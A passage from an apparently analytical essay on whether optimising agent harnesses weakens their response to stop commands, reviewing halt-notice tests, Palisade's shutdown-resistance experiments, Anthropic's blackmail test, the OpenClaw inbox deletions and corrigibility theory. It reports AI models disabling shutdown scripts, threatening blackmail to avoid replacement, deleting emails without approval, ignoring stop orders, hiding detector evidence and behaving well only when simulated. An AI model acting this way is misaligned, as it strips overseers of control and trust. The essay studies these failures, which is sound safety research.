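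This is good evidence that optimising a score can weaken a program's response to a user who withdraws permission. In 60 of the 61 cases where an unsafe program replaced a safe one, the cost fell. The proposer also mattered. When the instructions asked for clearer code instead of lower cost, 30 of the 72 programs still ended up unsafe, compared with 48 when they asked for lower cost. In a smaller, separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the cost of the consent tasks by about 76% without ever producing an unsafe program. But the pressure in these searches was to ask less often, and the user withdrew permission for future actions without interrupting a job in progress. The result therefore supports the general mechanism of a correlated response more than a link from persistence to ignored stops.

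The same paper also tests agents in conversation with a user. A search revised how much of the conversation an airline or retail agent saw and what notes it worked from. Before the search and again after six generations, the researchers replayed seven conversations in which the user withdrew permission, and checked whether the agent would still go ahead with its next action. Each figure in the table is out of 224 trials.

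| Exchanges after the withdrawal | Unauthorised actions before the search | Unauthorised actions after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 40 |
| 12 | 21 | 17 |

The agents always respected a withdrawal they had just read but sometimes disregarded it after further conversation, and the search made no clear difference. These results combine four versions of the search. In the version that most directly pursued lower cost, unauthorised actions went from 16 to 14 out of 168. This is the closest published result to a direct test, and it shows no harm. But it is weak evidence that such searches are safe, because this version hardly changed the agent. It cut token use by 4.5%, and the share of tasks solved went from 53% to 51%, which could easily be chance.

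## What running agents do when told to stop

Several groups have measured how often a running agent stops or changes course when told to. People wrote all the harnesses in these studies, and some experiments used a model with no tools, so the results can't show whether a design search makes agents less likely to comply. They do give a rough idea of the compliance rates from which a search would start.

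### Halting a server check

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told agents to stop in the middle of a routine job. The agent connected to a server and had to report the server's disk use, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. Its only tool ran read-only commands, and the job typically took four commands. After the first or second, the test program delivered a halt notice with instructions for any automated agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

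In half of the halted runs, the program added the notice to the output of the agent's latest command, and in the other half it inserted the same text into the conversation as a separate message. A run counted as stopped only if the agent issued no commands after the notice. Munirathinam also recorded whether the agent's final message mentioned the halt. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each did half of the runs.

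| Condition | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Notice as a separate message | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In 20 further runs with no stop notice, the agents always completed the task. Agents that received the notice ran about 2.5 more commands on average. A four-command task has three commands left after the first and two after the second, so the notice does not seem to have shortened the work.

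The two channels failed for different reasons. Munirathinam suggests that the models skimmed past the notice in the command output because they were looking for the disk and memory figures. They may instead have disregarded it on purpose. Attackers can plant instructions in tool output, so developers train models to give it less authority than a message from the user. A model that ignores a halt notice there may be doing what its developer intended.

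Neither explanation fits the stop notices sent as separate messages, because the agents always mentioned those afterwards. They tended to run the remaining commands, write the summary and only then report that they had been asked to stop. Munirathinam acknowledges that finishing two or three harmless commands could be a way of winding down, though the notice explicitly ruled this out. The same habit would do more damage if the remaining commands deleted files or sent payments.

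Munirathinam then repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the notice in the command output after the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs and mentioned the halt in 19. GPT-4o-mini, retested for comparison, stopped in none of 20. Without a notice, Gemini completed the whole check in all ten runs, so it was responding to the halt rather than finishing early.

These samples are small. If an agent stops in none of $n$ independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true stopping rate is

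$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

This is 17% for 20 runs and 9% for 40. For Gemini, the interval runs from 56% to 94%. The gap between the models is too large to be chance, but the intervals only account for variation between runs of one task on one server. The models also date from 2024 (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), so current models may behave quite differently.

### Refusing to start and agreeing to stop

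A model's willingness to withdraw before starting a task poorly predicts whether it will stop partway through. In a separate experiment, Munirathinam's agents had to report the free disk space on a server whose login banner prohibited automated access and included a request for AI agents to disconnect. The table compares how often each model withdrew at the banner with how often it stopped during the server check, with both channels combined.

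| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped during the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Munirathinam concludes that agents cooperate less once they have begun to work. This is clearly true of the two OpenAI models, but Gemini stopped during the task at least as readily as it withdrew at login, and the difference between its two rates could be chance. GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the login banner but never obeyed the halt during the task, so testing only one kind of obedience can mislead.

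The response also depends on who seems to be giving the order. In a smaller test, the prompt stated that the server's owner had authorised the disk check. GPT-4o then ignored the banner in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time. Ignoring the banner may be right if the owner has given permission, so the measured rate reflects both how willing a model is to stop and whose instructions it puts first.

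Milder requests had little effect. When the banner's request was to slow down rather than leave, agents sent about as many commands as they did with no banner. When the request was only to note a warning and continue, none of them passed the warning on to the operator.

### A harness that ends the loop itself

A harness can stop an agent without the model's cooperation. Munirathinam wrote an interceptor that scans each tool result for the halt notice before the model sees it. If the notice is there, the interceptor ends the loop, so the model never gets to decide whether to continue.

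The test used a simulated task and six models from four developers. Each model did 20 runs with the interceptor and 20 in which the harness left the decision to the model.

| | Stopped | Actions after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | 120 of 120 | 0 |
| Model decides | 28 of 120 | 195 |

The perfect score measures whether the program works, because the code ends the loop whenever it finds the notice, regardless of what the model says. The run could still have failed because of a bug, for example when a model requested several tools at once, but it didn't. The interceptor also did not end any of 60 runs that contained no notice.

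The second row is more informative about the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, which make up most of the 28 stops. The other five models each stopped in five runs or fewer. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than the models in the original halt test, so the low rates were not limited to GPT-4o and its smaller version. As before, the notice arrived in a tool result, which a cautious model may have good reason to disregard.

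Munirathinam's interceptor acts when a tool returns a result, so a ten-minute command would finish before the loop ended. It has no effect on processes that run outside the loop. An agent that opened a file containing the notice, such as the notice's own documentation, would presumably stop too. A search that can edit the harness might also be able to edit the interceptor.

### Failing to adapt to a new request

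An agent can handle an interruption badly without resisting it. The simulated users in *When Users Change Their Mind* sent a message the agent needed to get the right answer, and none of them told it to stop. The message supplied a missing detail in the addition tasks, corrected a mistake in the revision tasks and removed a condition in the retraction tasks.

By default, the message arrived after 60% of the steps the agent had taken in an uninterrupted run. The agent then continued from the same web page, and the evaluator judged the result against the corrected request. The table gives the share of the 165 tasks that each model solved.

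| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

For comparison, *When Users Change Their Mind* scored runs in which the agent never received the message. In these runs, agents solved 8% to 13% of the addition tasks, 1% to 5% of the revision tasks and 13% to 30% of the retraction tasks. All the models therefore made some use of the messages. But the agents in the comparison runs were bound to do badly because they were working from the wrong request. These runs don't show how well they would have done with the right request from the start, so we can't tell how many of the failures in the interrupted runs came from the interruption rather than the difficulty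 of the task.

In one failure, the user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent could acknowledge the change and still get the answer wrong, because the old starting point remained in the map's "From" field. In the successful run, it edited the field, recalculated both routes and answered. The same failure to apply a new instruction to work already in progress could affect a partial stop, such as an order to leave one folder alone when the agent has already prepared a command that changes it.

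The timing of a message affected the models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 30% to 24%. When a message comes late, the agent has more finished work to reuse but also more to undo.

Some failing agents also did more work after receiving an update. On addition tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without an update, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens when it received one. This is persistence in the ordinary sense, since the user wanted the agent to continue.

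### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models before they had given any answer. Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they respond. Wu and colleagues cut this off after a fraction $X$ of its usual length, inserted a message and let the model continue:

$$M(q,\, r_{:X},\, i) \mapsto (r',\, a')$$

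Here $M$ is the model, $q$ the question, $r_{:X}$ the reasoning so far and $i$ the interruption. The model then produces any further reasoning $r'$ and the answer $a'$. In the main tests, three fairly small models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, solved mathematics and programming problems without tools.

The interruption closest to a stop closed the reasoning section, after which the model should answer without reasoning further. The models did begin to answer, and their answers were usually better when the interruption came later. But on hard problems, an early interruption could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual, because the model continued its reasoning in the answer. On programming problems, it often did so in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage".

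Leakage shows that closing one section of a model's output doesn't limit how much work the model does. The model was interrupted to get an answer and it gave one, so leakage is different from ignoring a user who wants the agent to stop. A harness could prevent further text by not requesting any.

A gentler interruption was a request to answer faster. Two of the three models generally shortened their reasoning and lost little accuracy on easy problems. On harder ones, they sometimes stopped reasoning within a few words and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. In these cases the models responded too strongly to pressure to finish instead of resisting it.

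The third kind of interruption changed the problem. In one example, a programming task stated that judges give scores from 0 to $y$, and the update corrected the range to start at 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late, often because the model doubted that the update was genuine and went back to the original version. Some doubt was understandable, because the test program had inserted the update into the model's own reasoning, where a user's words don't normally appear.

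The remedy that Wu and colleagues tried supports this explanation. After each update, they added a sentence in the model's own voice saying that the update came from the user and that the reasoning should take it into account. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the hardest set, though Qwen3-8B remained unreliable on programming problems. Sending the update as a new user message also worked better than inserting it without explanation. The way a harness presents a message can therefore determine whether the model acts on it, even when the model is not resisting the change.

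### Shutdown before the work is finished

The best-known experiments on resistance to shutdown come from Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published them in 2025 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design, in which thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by disabling or altering the script.

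According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions didn't mention it. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the message added that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and fell to 2% with an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else.

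The position of the instruction to allow shutdown mattered as well as its wording. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an account of a one-week replication, reports that models in the original experiments resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which sets a model's general rules, than when it was in the user's message. This probably explains why Munirathinam, summarising the same work, gives 97% as the highest rate of resistance among models told to allow shutdown.

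In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued that unclear instructions explain the result better than a wish to survive. They rebuilt the test from transcripts that Palisade released. They counted a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

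| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if a message announced one | 84% |
| That allowing it took precedence over all other instructions, and how to do so | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The 7% can't be compared directly with Palisade's figures because this count was much stricter. A model that tried to submit its answers early or looked at the script before accepting the shutdown counted as non-compliant, even if it interfered with nothing. But in several of the 16% of runs that failed after a warning, Gemini tried to rename the file or remove the permission that allowed the script to run.

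Some of the other failures came from confusion about how to comply. The model had to request the next task to be shut down, but Gemini sometimes ended its turn without running any command, apparently to accept the shutdown. In many harnesses this would have ended the run. The third wording in the table both fixed this problem and set the priority, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

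Rajamanoharan and Nanda also removed the conflict between the two instructions by having the shutdown request arrive after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, even with the original wording. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs, and the clearer wording also eliminated their resistance during the task. Zero failures in 1,000 runs are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4% under the conditions tested.

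BlueDot's replication used Palisade's code and its measure of successful interference. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini bypassed shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording modelled on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, the count fell to zero. This confirms, for one model, that the effect of the wording doesn't depend on DeepMind's version of the test.

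### What the shutdown dispute leaves open

It is debatable whether the original instruction was ambiguous. In the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader compared it to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it, and suggested that a person who then hid the pen would not have misunderstood. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, a player may assume that the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

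Gemini's reasoning gives the escape-room comparison some support. It speculated that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the warning, and in 33% of the noncompliant runs without a warning. This explanation makes the behaviour less sinister, but the behaviour is still unsafe because an agent at work may also misread a real stop instruction as part of its task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the result as evidence of a risk of accidents.

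Palisade's researchers had also tested clearer wording, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried that wording in their version of the test and found it less effective than their own. They took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to how an instruction is phrased. This sensitivity is also a reason for caution, because a user can't know in advance whether a sensible instruction will work.

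The two groups disagree less about the cause. In *All Compute Is Food*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish attributed the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a survival drive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that models accept shutdown once the work is done fits this explanation well. A drive to complete tasks is also more relevant here because it is much closer to what a benchmark score rewards.

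How reassuring the clearer instructions are remains disputed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested them on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but not on Grok 4, where instructions had worked least well. Another reader objected that an instruction can suppress only behaviour that somebody has anticipated, and that people can't list every unwanted action in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that a general rule, such as one that allowing shutdown always comes first, could be enough if models reliably followed it. The experiments support the narrower claim that a specific, well-written rule works in a specific setting.

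An experiment at Anthropic complicates the explanation that models resist shutdown only to finish their tasks. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a follow-up, most of the models tested still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell whether this came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up. Because the test involved a planned replacement rather than an interruption during a task, it is better evidence about motives than about how often agents ignore a user who tells them to stop.

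Thorstad asks whether results like Palisade's support the view that future AI systems could resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. He accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues against the larger conclusion because the task involved no serious harm, the evidence came from a single task in a single study, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions could remove the behaviour.

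The first two reasons are strong. The third holds only when the models had been told to allow shutdown, because without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The fourth has the gap already mentioned, since DeepMind's researchers didn't test the clearest wording on Grok 4. Thorstad also treats the news that a newer model would take over as having helped persuade the models to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had added that news to make compliance harder, and compliance was already at 100% without it, so the result can't show that it helped.

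His standard is also higher than an ordinary user needs. A user who wants to stop an agent from editing the wrong files doesn't need to know whether the same model would resist during a catastrophe. At the 2% rate that remained for Grok 4 under the strongest wording, an agent would still override about 20 of every 1,000 shutdowns, which is a high failure rate for a stop button even though it is low for a model's own behaviour.

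### The OpenClaw inbox

In a February 2026 case, several of these problems occurred together in ordinary use. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then gave the agent access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting messages without waiting for her approval.

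Screenshots that Yue posted, described by the programmer Simon Willison, show her trying to stop the agent by text message. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally to "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Yue as saying she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

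Yue said that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, a step in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew what the model could read, which triggered this step. If she is right, the agent wasn't defying the instruction to wait, because it no longer had it. A harness whose code required her approval before each deletion would have enforced that rule no matter how often the conversation was summarized.

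The Darwin Gödel Machine's winning agent also uses compaction. Runs that succeed only because of compaction would raise the agent's benchmark score, but the score would be unlikely to show whether the summary had kept a user's restriction.

Lost context is a better explanation for why the deletions began than for why they continued. Yue sent her orders to stop after the agent had started deleting, so the compaction that removed her first instruction can't have removed those orders. The harness may have held her messages in a queue until a long command finished, as Anthropic's harness does with typed corrections. The comment about looping fits this, since a single script can delete many emails without giving the model another turn. Alternatively, the model may have received the messages and continued with its task, as GPT-4o did after a halt notice. A log of when each message reached the model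 would show whether the fault was in the harness or the model.

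## What selected persistence means for corrigibility

Whether the fault lay in the harness or the model affects whether the agent counts as incorrigible, though it made no difference to Yue's emails. The theory of corrigibility developed around agents that reason about their own shutdown, but a harness found by search may resist a stop without reasoning about anything.

### Four conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the definition that much later work starts from. A corrigible system must:

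1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the breakage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates subsystems or modifies itself.

Retrying many times doesn't by itself violate the condition on shutdown, but the constructed wrapper that catches a cancellation and starts again does. That wrapper still allows alteration, since a developer can edit the file between runs and nothing in the file prevents it.

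The condition on deception is harder to apply to a program. Crewroom reported that a command had stopped while it was still running, which left the operator with a false belief. But Soares and colleagues prohibit attempts to deceive, and the harness only printed a status message too early. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted the markers its detector relied on came closer to attempting deception, because it got a perfect score by hiding evidence.

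Almost no harness tends to repair its own safety measures, which would require it to test its stop code and warn somebody when the test failed. Seed designs usually lack this tendency too, so its absence from a searched design is not evidence that selection did harm.

Of the requirements for corrigibility, preserving control through changes is the most relevant to a design search, because each round produces a modified system. A background job is also a subsystem, and it fails this requirement if it keeps running after the agent is stopped.

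Soares and colleagues showed how an agent can accept its own shutdown and still fail to preserve control. They considered an agent with a shutdown button and gave it the utility function

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

Here $U_N$ measures success at ordinary work, $U_S$ rewards shutting down, and $f$ is a correction that makes the agent expect equal value whether or not the button is pressed. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't sacrifice any of its ordinary work to change the probability of a press. But until a press, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't do even slightly worse at its ordinary work to make the machinery obey a shutdown command.

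A search that tests designs only on uninterrupted tasks also fails to measure whether they obey stop commands. Suppose one design solves 70.0% of tasks and obeys 99% of stop commands, while another solves 70.1% and obeys 10%. With accurate enough measurements, the search keeps the second design. In practice, chance would often decide between scores this close, but obedience would still not affect the choice.

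### Reasoned and selected resistance

The classic argument that AI systems will resist shutdown comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems will protect themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so allowing itself to be switched off has very low value by its own standards. To resist, it needs a goal, the ability to predict that being stopped would frustrate that goal, and some way to prevent the stop, but it doesn't need a survival instinct.

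Selected resistance requires none of these. As the Price equation shows, a retry wrapper can spread because designs that contain it score higher, and any fault in how it handles cancellation spreads with it. Soares and colleagues mention an older example of selection producing a strange result. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones, to evolve an electronic oscillator. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers, although no part of the circuit represented a plan to do this.

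The two kinds of resistance should behave differently in new situations. An agent that reasons about its goal can find new ways to avoid being stopped, and if one fails it can look for another. A wrapper that discards a cancel signal does so regardless of how much the stop would set back the task, and it won't disable a second stop button that works by another route. Omohundro made a similar contrast in his talk between evolution, which acts only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, and a system that examines itself, which can consider every possible weakness.

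In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to prove a version of the prediction about reasoning agents. They imagined an agent in a situation unlike its training, where it can either shut down or move to states that it can revisit indefinitely. Any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. If the agent values the future enough, it then does better by staying active and collecting the larger reward repeatedly. With nine such states, at most one in ten of the reward functions related by these swaps favours shutdown.

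Applying this result to real agents assumes that all reward functions consistent with an agent's training are equally likely. Thorstad rejects that assumption because models generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because albino snakes were missing from its training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues: what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has. These objections weaken the claim that resistance is likely by default, but they don't show that an agent whose reasoning already leads it to resist would use only familiar methods.

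What inspection reveals should also depend on where the resistance comes from. A developer can find the faulty wrapper by reading the code, and an automated rule like Sonar's can flag it. Faults that arise between components are harder to spot, because the stop code and the new background job may each look correct alone. If the resistance comes from the model's reasoning, the harness may contain no fault, and the evidence will be in the model's actions and perhaps its written reasoning. Selection can also act on the model itself. HPO trains the model as well as revising the harness, so a habit of persisting could end up in the model's weights, where nobody can simply read it.

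Repairing the wrapper takes two lines of code, and the wrapper does nothing to undo them. Omohundro, by contrast, expected a reasoning system to treat a barrier as a problem to solve. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about penalties for bad behaviour, which they compare to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a system that never has an incentive to resist.

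Repairs to an agent's code may not last if the search continues, because a later round may edit the repaired code. The *Masked Erosion* experiments showed that safeguards are especially vulnerable if they use up steps. Over many rounds, a search can therefore undo corrections much as a reasoning agent might, even if no model involved has a reason to oppose them.

### What an off switch is worth

A reasoning agent may also have a reason to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can immediately take an action whose value to the person is $U$, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide.

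Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, so the best the robot can do without consulting anybody is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. If it asks, a rational person who knows $U$ allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Asking is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

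Suppose an email agent plans to delete 500 old messages. It estimates an 80% chance that this will save its user some trouble, with a value of 10, and a 20% chance that it will destroy something important, with a value of -30.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Do nothing | – | 0 |
| Ask a user who always decides correctly | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |

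The six units gained by asking are the expected loss that the user prevents.

But real users make mistakes. If this user makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case, asking is worth $8 - 14e$, which is still better than deleting at once as long as $e$ is below about 43%. An agent that is 98% sure the deletion is harmless has less to gain from asking, and should ask only if the user is wrong less than about 6% of the time. If the agent is completely certain, any chance of a user mistake makes asking worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An agent that decides for itself whether to obey is therefore dangerous if it is overconfident.

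*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxed the assumption of a rational overseer, extending the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. It found that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can sometimes do better by acting on that person's underlying preferences than by obeying literally. Soares and colleagues had earlier objected to relying on uncertainty. An agent told to maximise people's satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they expected it would still resist being turned off by people who don't want to be drugged.

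The value of asking also depends on the agent treating the person's decision as information. If people pressed the switch at random, with probability $q$ regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth only $2(1-q)$ in the email example, which is never better than deleting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike. A retry wrapper that handles a user's cancellation like a dropped connection is coded to treat that decision as uninformative.

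An ordinary benchmark can't measure the value of an off switch because it has no overseer to answer when an agent asks for permission. Waiting for permission therefore appears to be worth nothing, even if it would be worth 8 units to a real user.

A benchmark can show the value of letting an overseer stop an agent only if it scores some outcomes as worse than doing nothing. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, even with an overseer added, $U$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so $\max(U,0)$ always equals $U$ and asking the overseer has no advantage over acting.

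### Learners that ignore interruptions

An agent built to stop reliably might still learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and an operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, carrying earns only about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors.

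Safe interruptibility requires that interruptions leave no lasting bias in what the agent learns. After many interruptions, the agent's own choices must approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's actions, so the agent need not learn about it as part of its environment.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, which differs between two standard algorithms:

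$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even if an operator prevents the agent from taking it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including one the operator imposes.

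In a simplified version of the warehouse, let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. Going outside earns nothing immediately, carrying a box then earns 1, and standing still during an interruption earns 0. Q-learning's estimate for going outside is 0.9, no matter how often the operator intervenes. If the operator intervenes half the time, Sarsa's estimate averages 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to have Sarsa update its estimate with an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy.

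The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, and interruptions that always take effect could prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail at first, with the chance that they work rising towards certainty. This is reasonable in a simulation but awkward for an emergency stop. They also leave open whether algorithms that search directly over policies could easily be made safely interruptible.

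Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested one such algorithm, a form of evolution strategies, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. The algorithm varies a policy and favours versions that earn more total reward, without using any information about the structure of the task. In one small grid world, a supervisor might interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random.

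| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The algorithms that ignored interruptions also ignored how the whisky impaired their control over their own actions. Safe interruptibility depends on an agent ignoring certain influences on its behavior, which can be harmful in other situations.

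In a third environment, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it act for real. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task properly in the simulation but exploited a flaw in the reward when acting for real. Selection on reward alone produced behaviour that would mislead an overseer, even though no component reasoned about deception.

A design search judges a whole design by its total score, which makes it more like evolution strategies than Q-learning, so Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee for Q-learning doesn't apply to it. The search can create an incentive to disable an off switch, but only if interruptions occur during the search and reduce the score. If researchers added interruptions and counted each interrupted run as a failure, they would reward designs that evade interruption.

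It is unclear how quickly a design search would find such an evasion. Langlois and Everitt trained their grid-world agents for 100 million steps, while a typical Meta-Harness search tries about 60 designs. But the Meta-Harness proposer can see directly from the records of failed runs that a stop ended them.

### Indifference to the length of a run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing the motive to avoid shutdown by changing an agent's preferences. The agent would prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It could prefer finishing two tasks in an hour to finishing one in an hour, but it would have no preference between an hour of work and a day of work. It would then have no reason to use resources to resist shutdown so that it could run longer. *The Veto Variable* points out that, unlike the off-switch game, this approach doesn't require the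 agent to be uncertain about its objective.

Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents on this principle in simple grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. Training rewarded them for choosing evenly between the available game lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible in the length they chose. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

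Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful, because they can often do more good by running longer. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves, but pressing the button adds three more, enough time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while the trained agent sometimes chooses the short game and so collects fewer coins on average. Adding coins that can be reached only in the longer game increases this loss without limit.

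A benchmark score that rises with run length would penalize Thornley's agent in the same way. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, a perfect checker reports the result, and the agent can choose a run with time for one attempt or five. An agent that always chooses the longer run solves 83% of tasks. One that chooses each run half the time solves about 57%, so a search based on this score would discard that agent.

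Cullen and colleagues avoid this penalty by comparing an agent's result with the best possible result for a run of the same length. Both agents would then get full marks, but the measure would no longer show that one solves far more tasks. The loss could be smaller if the user sets the length of the run. An agent with no preference between one attempt and five can still make good use of five when the user allows them.

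### An obedient model in a disobedient system

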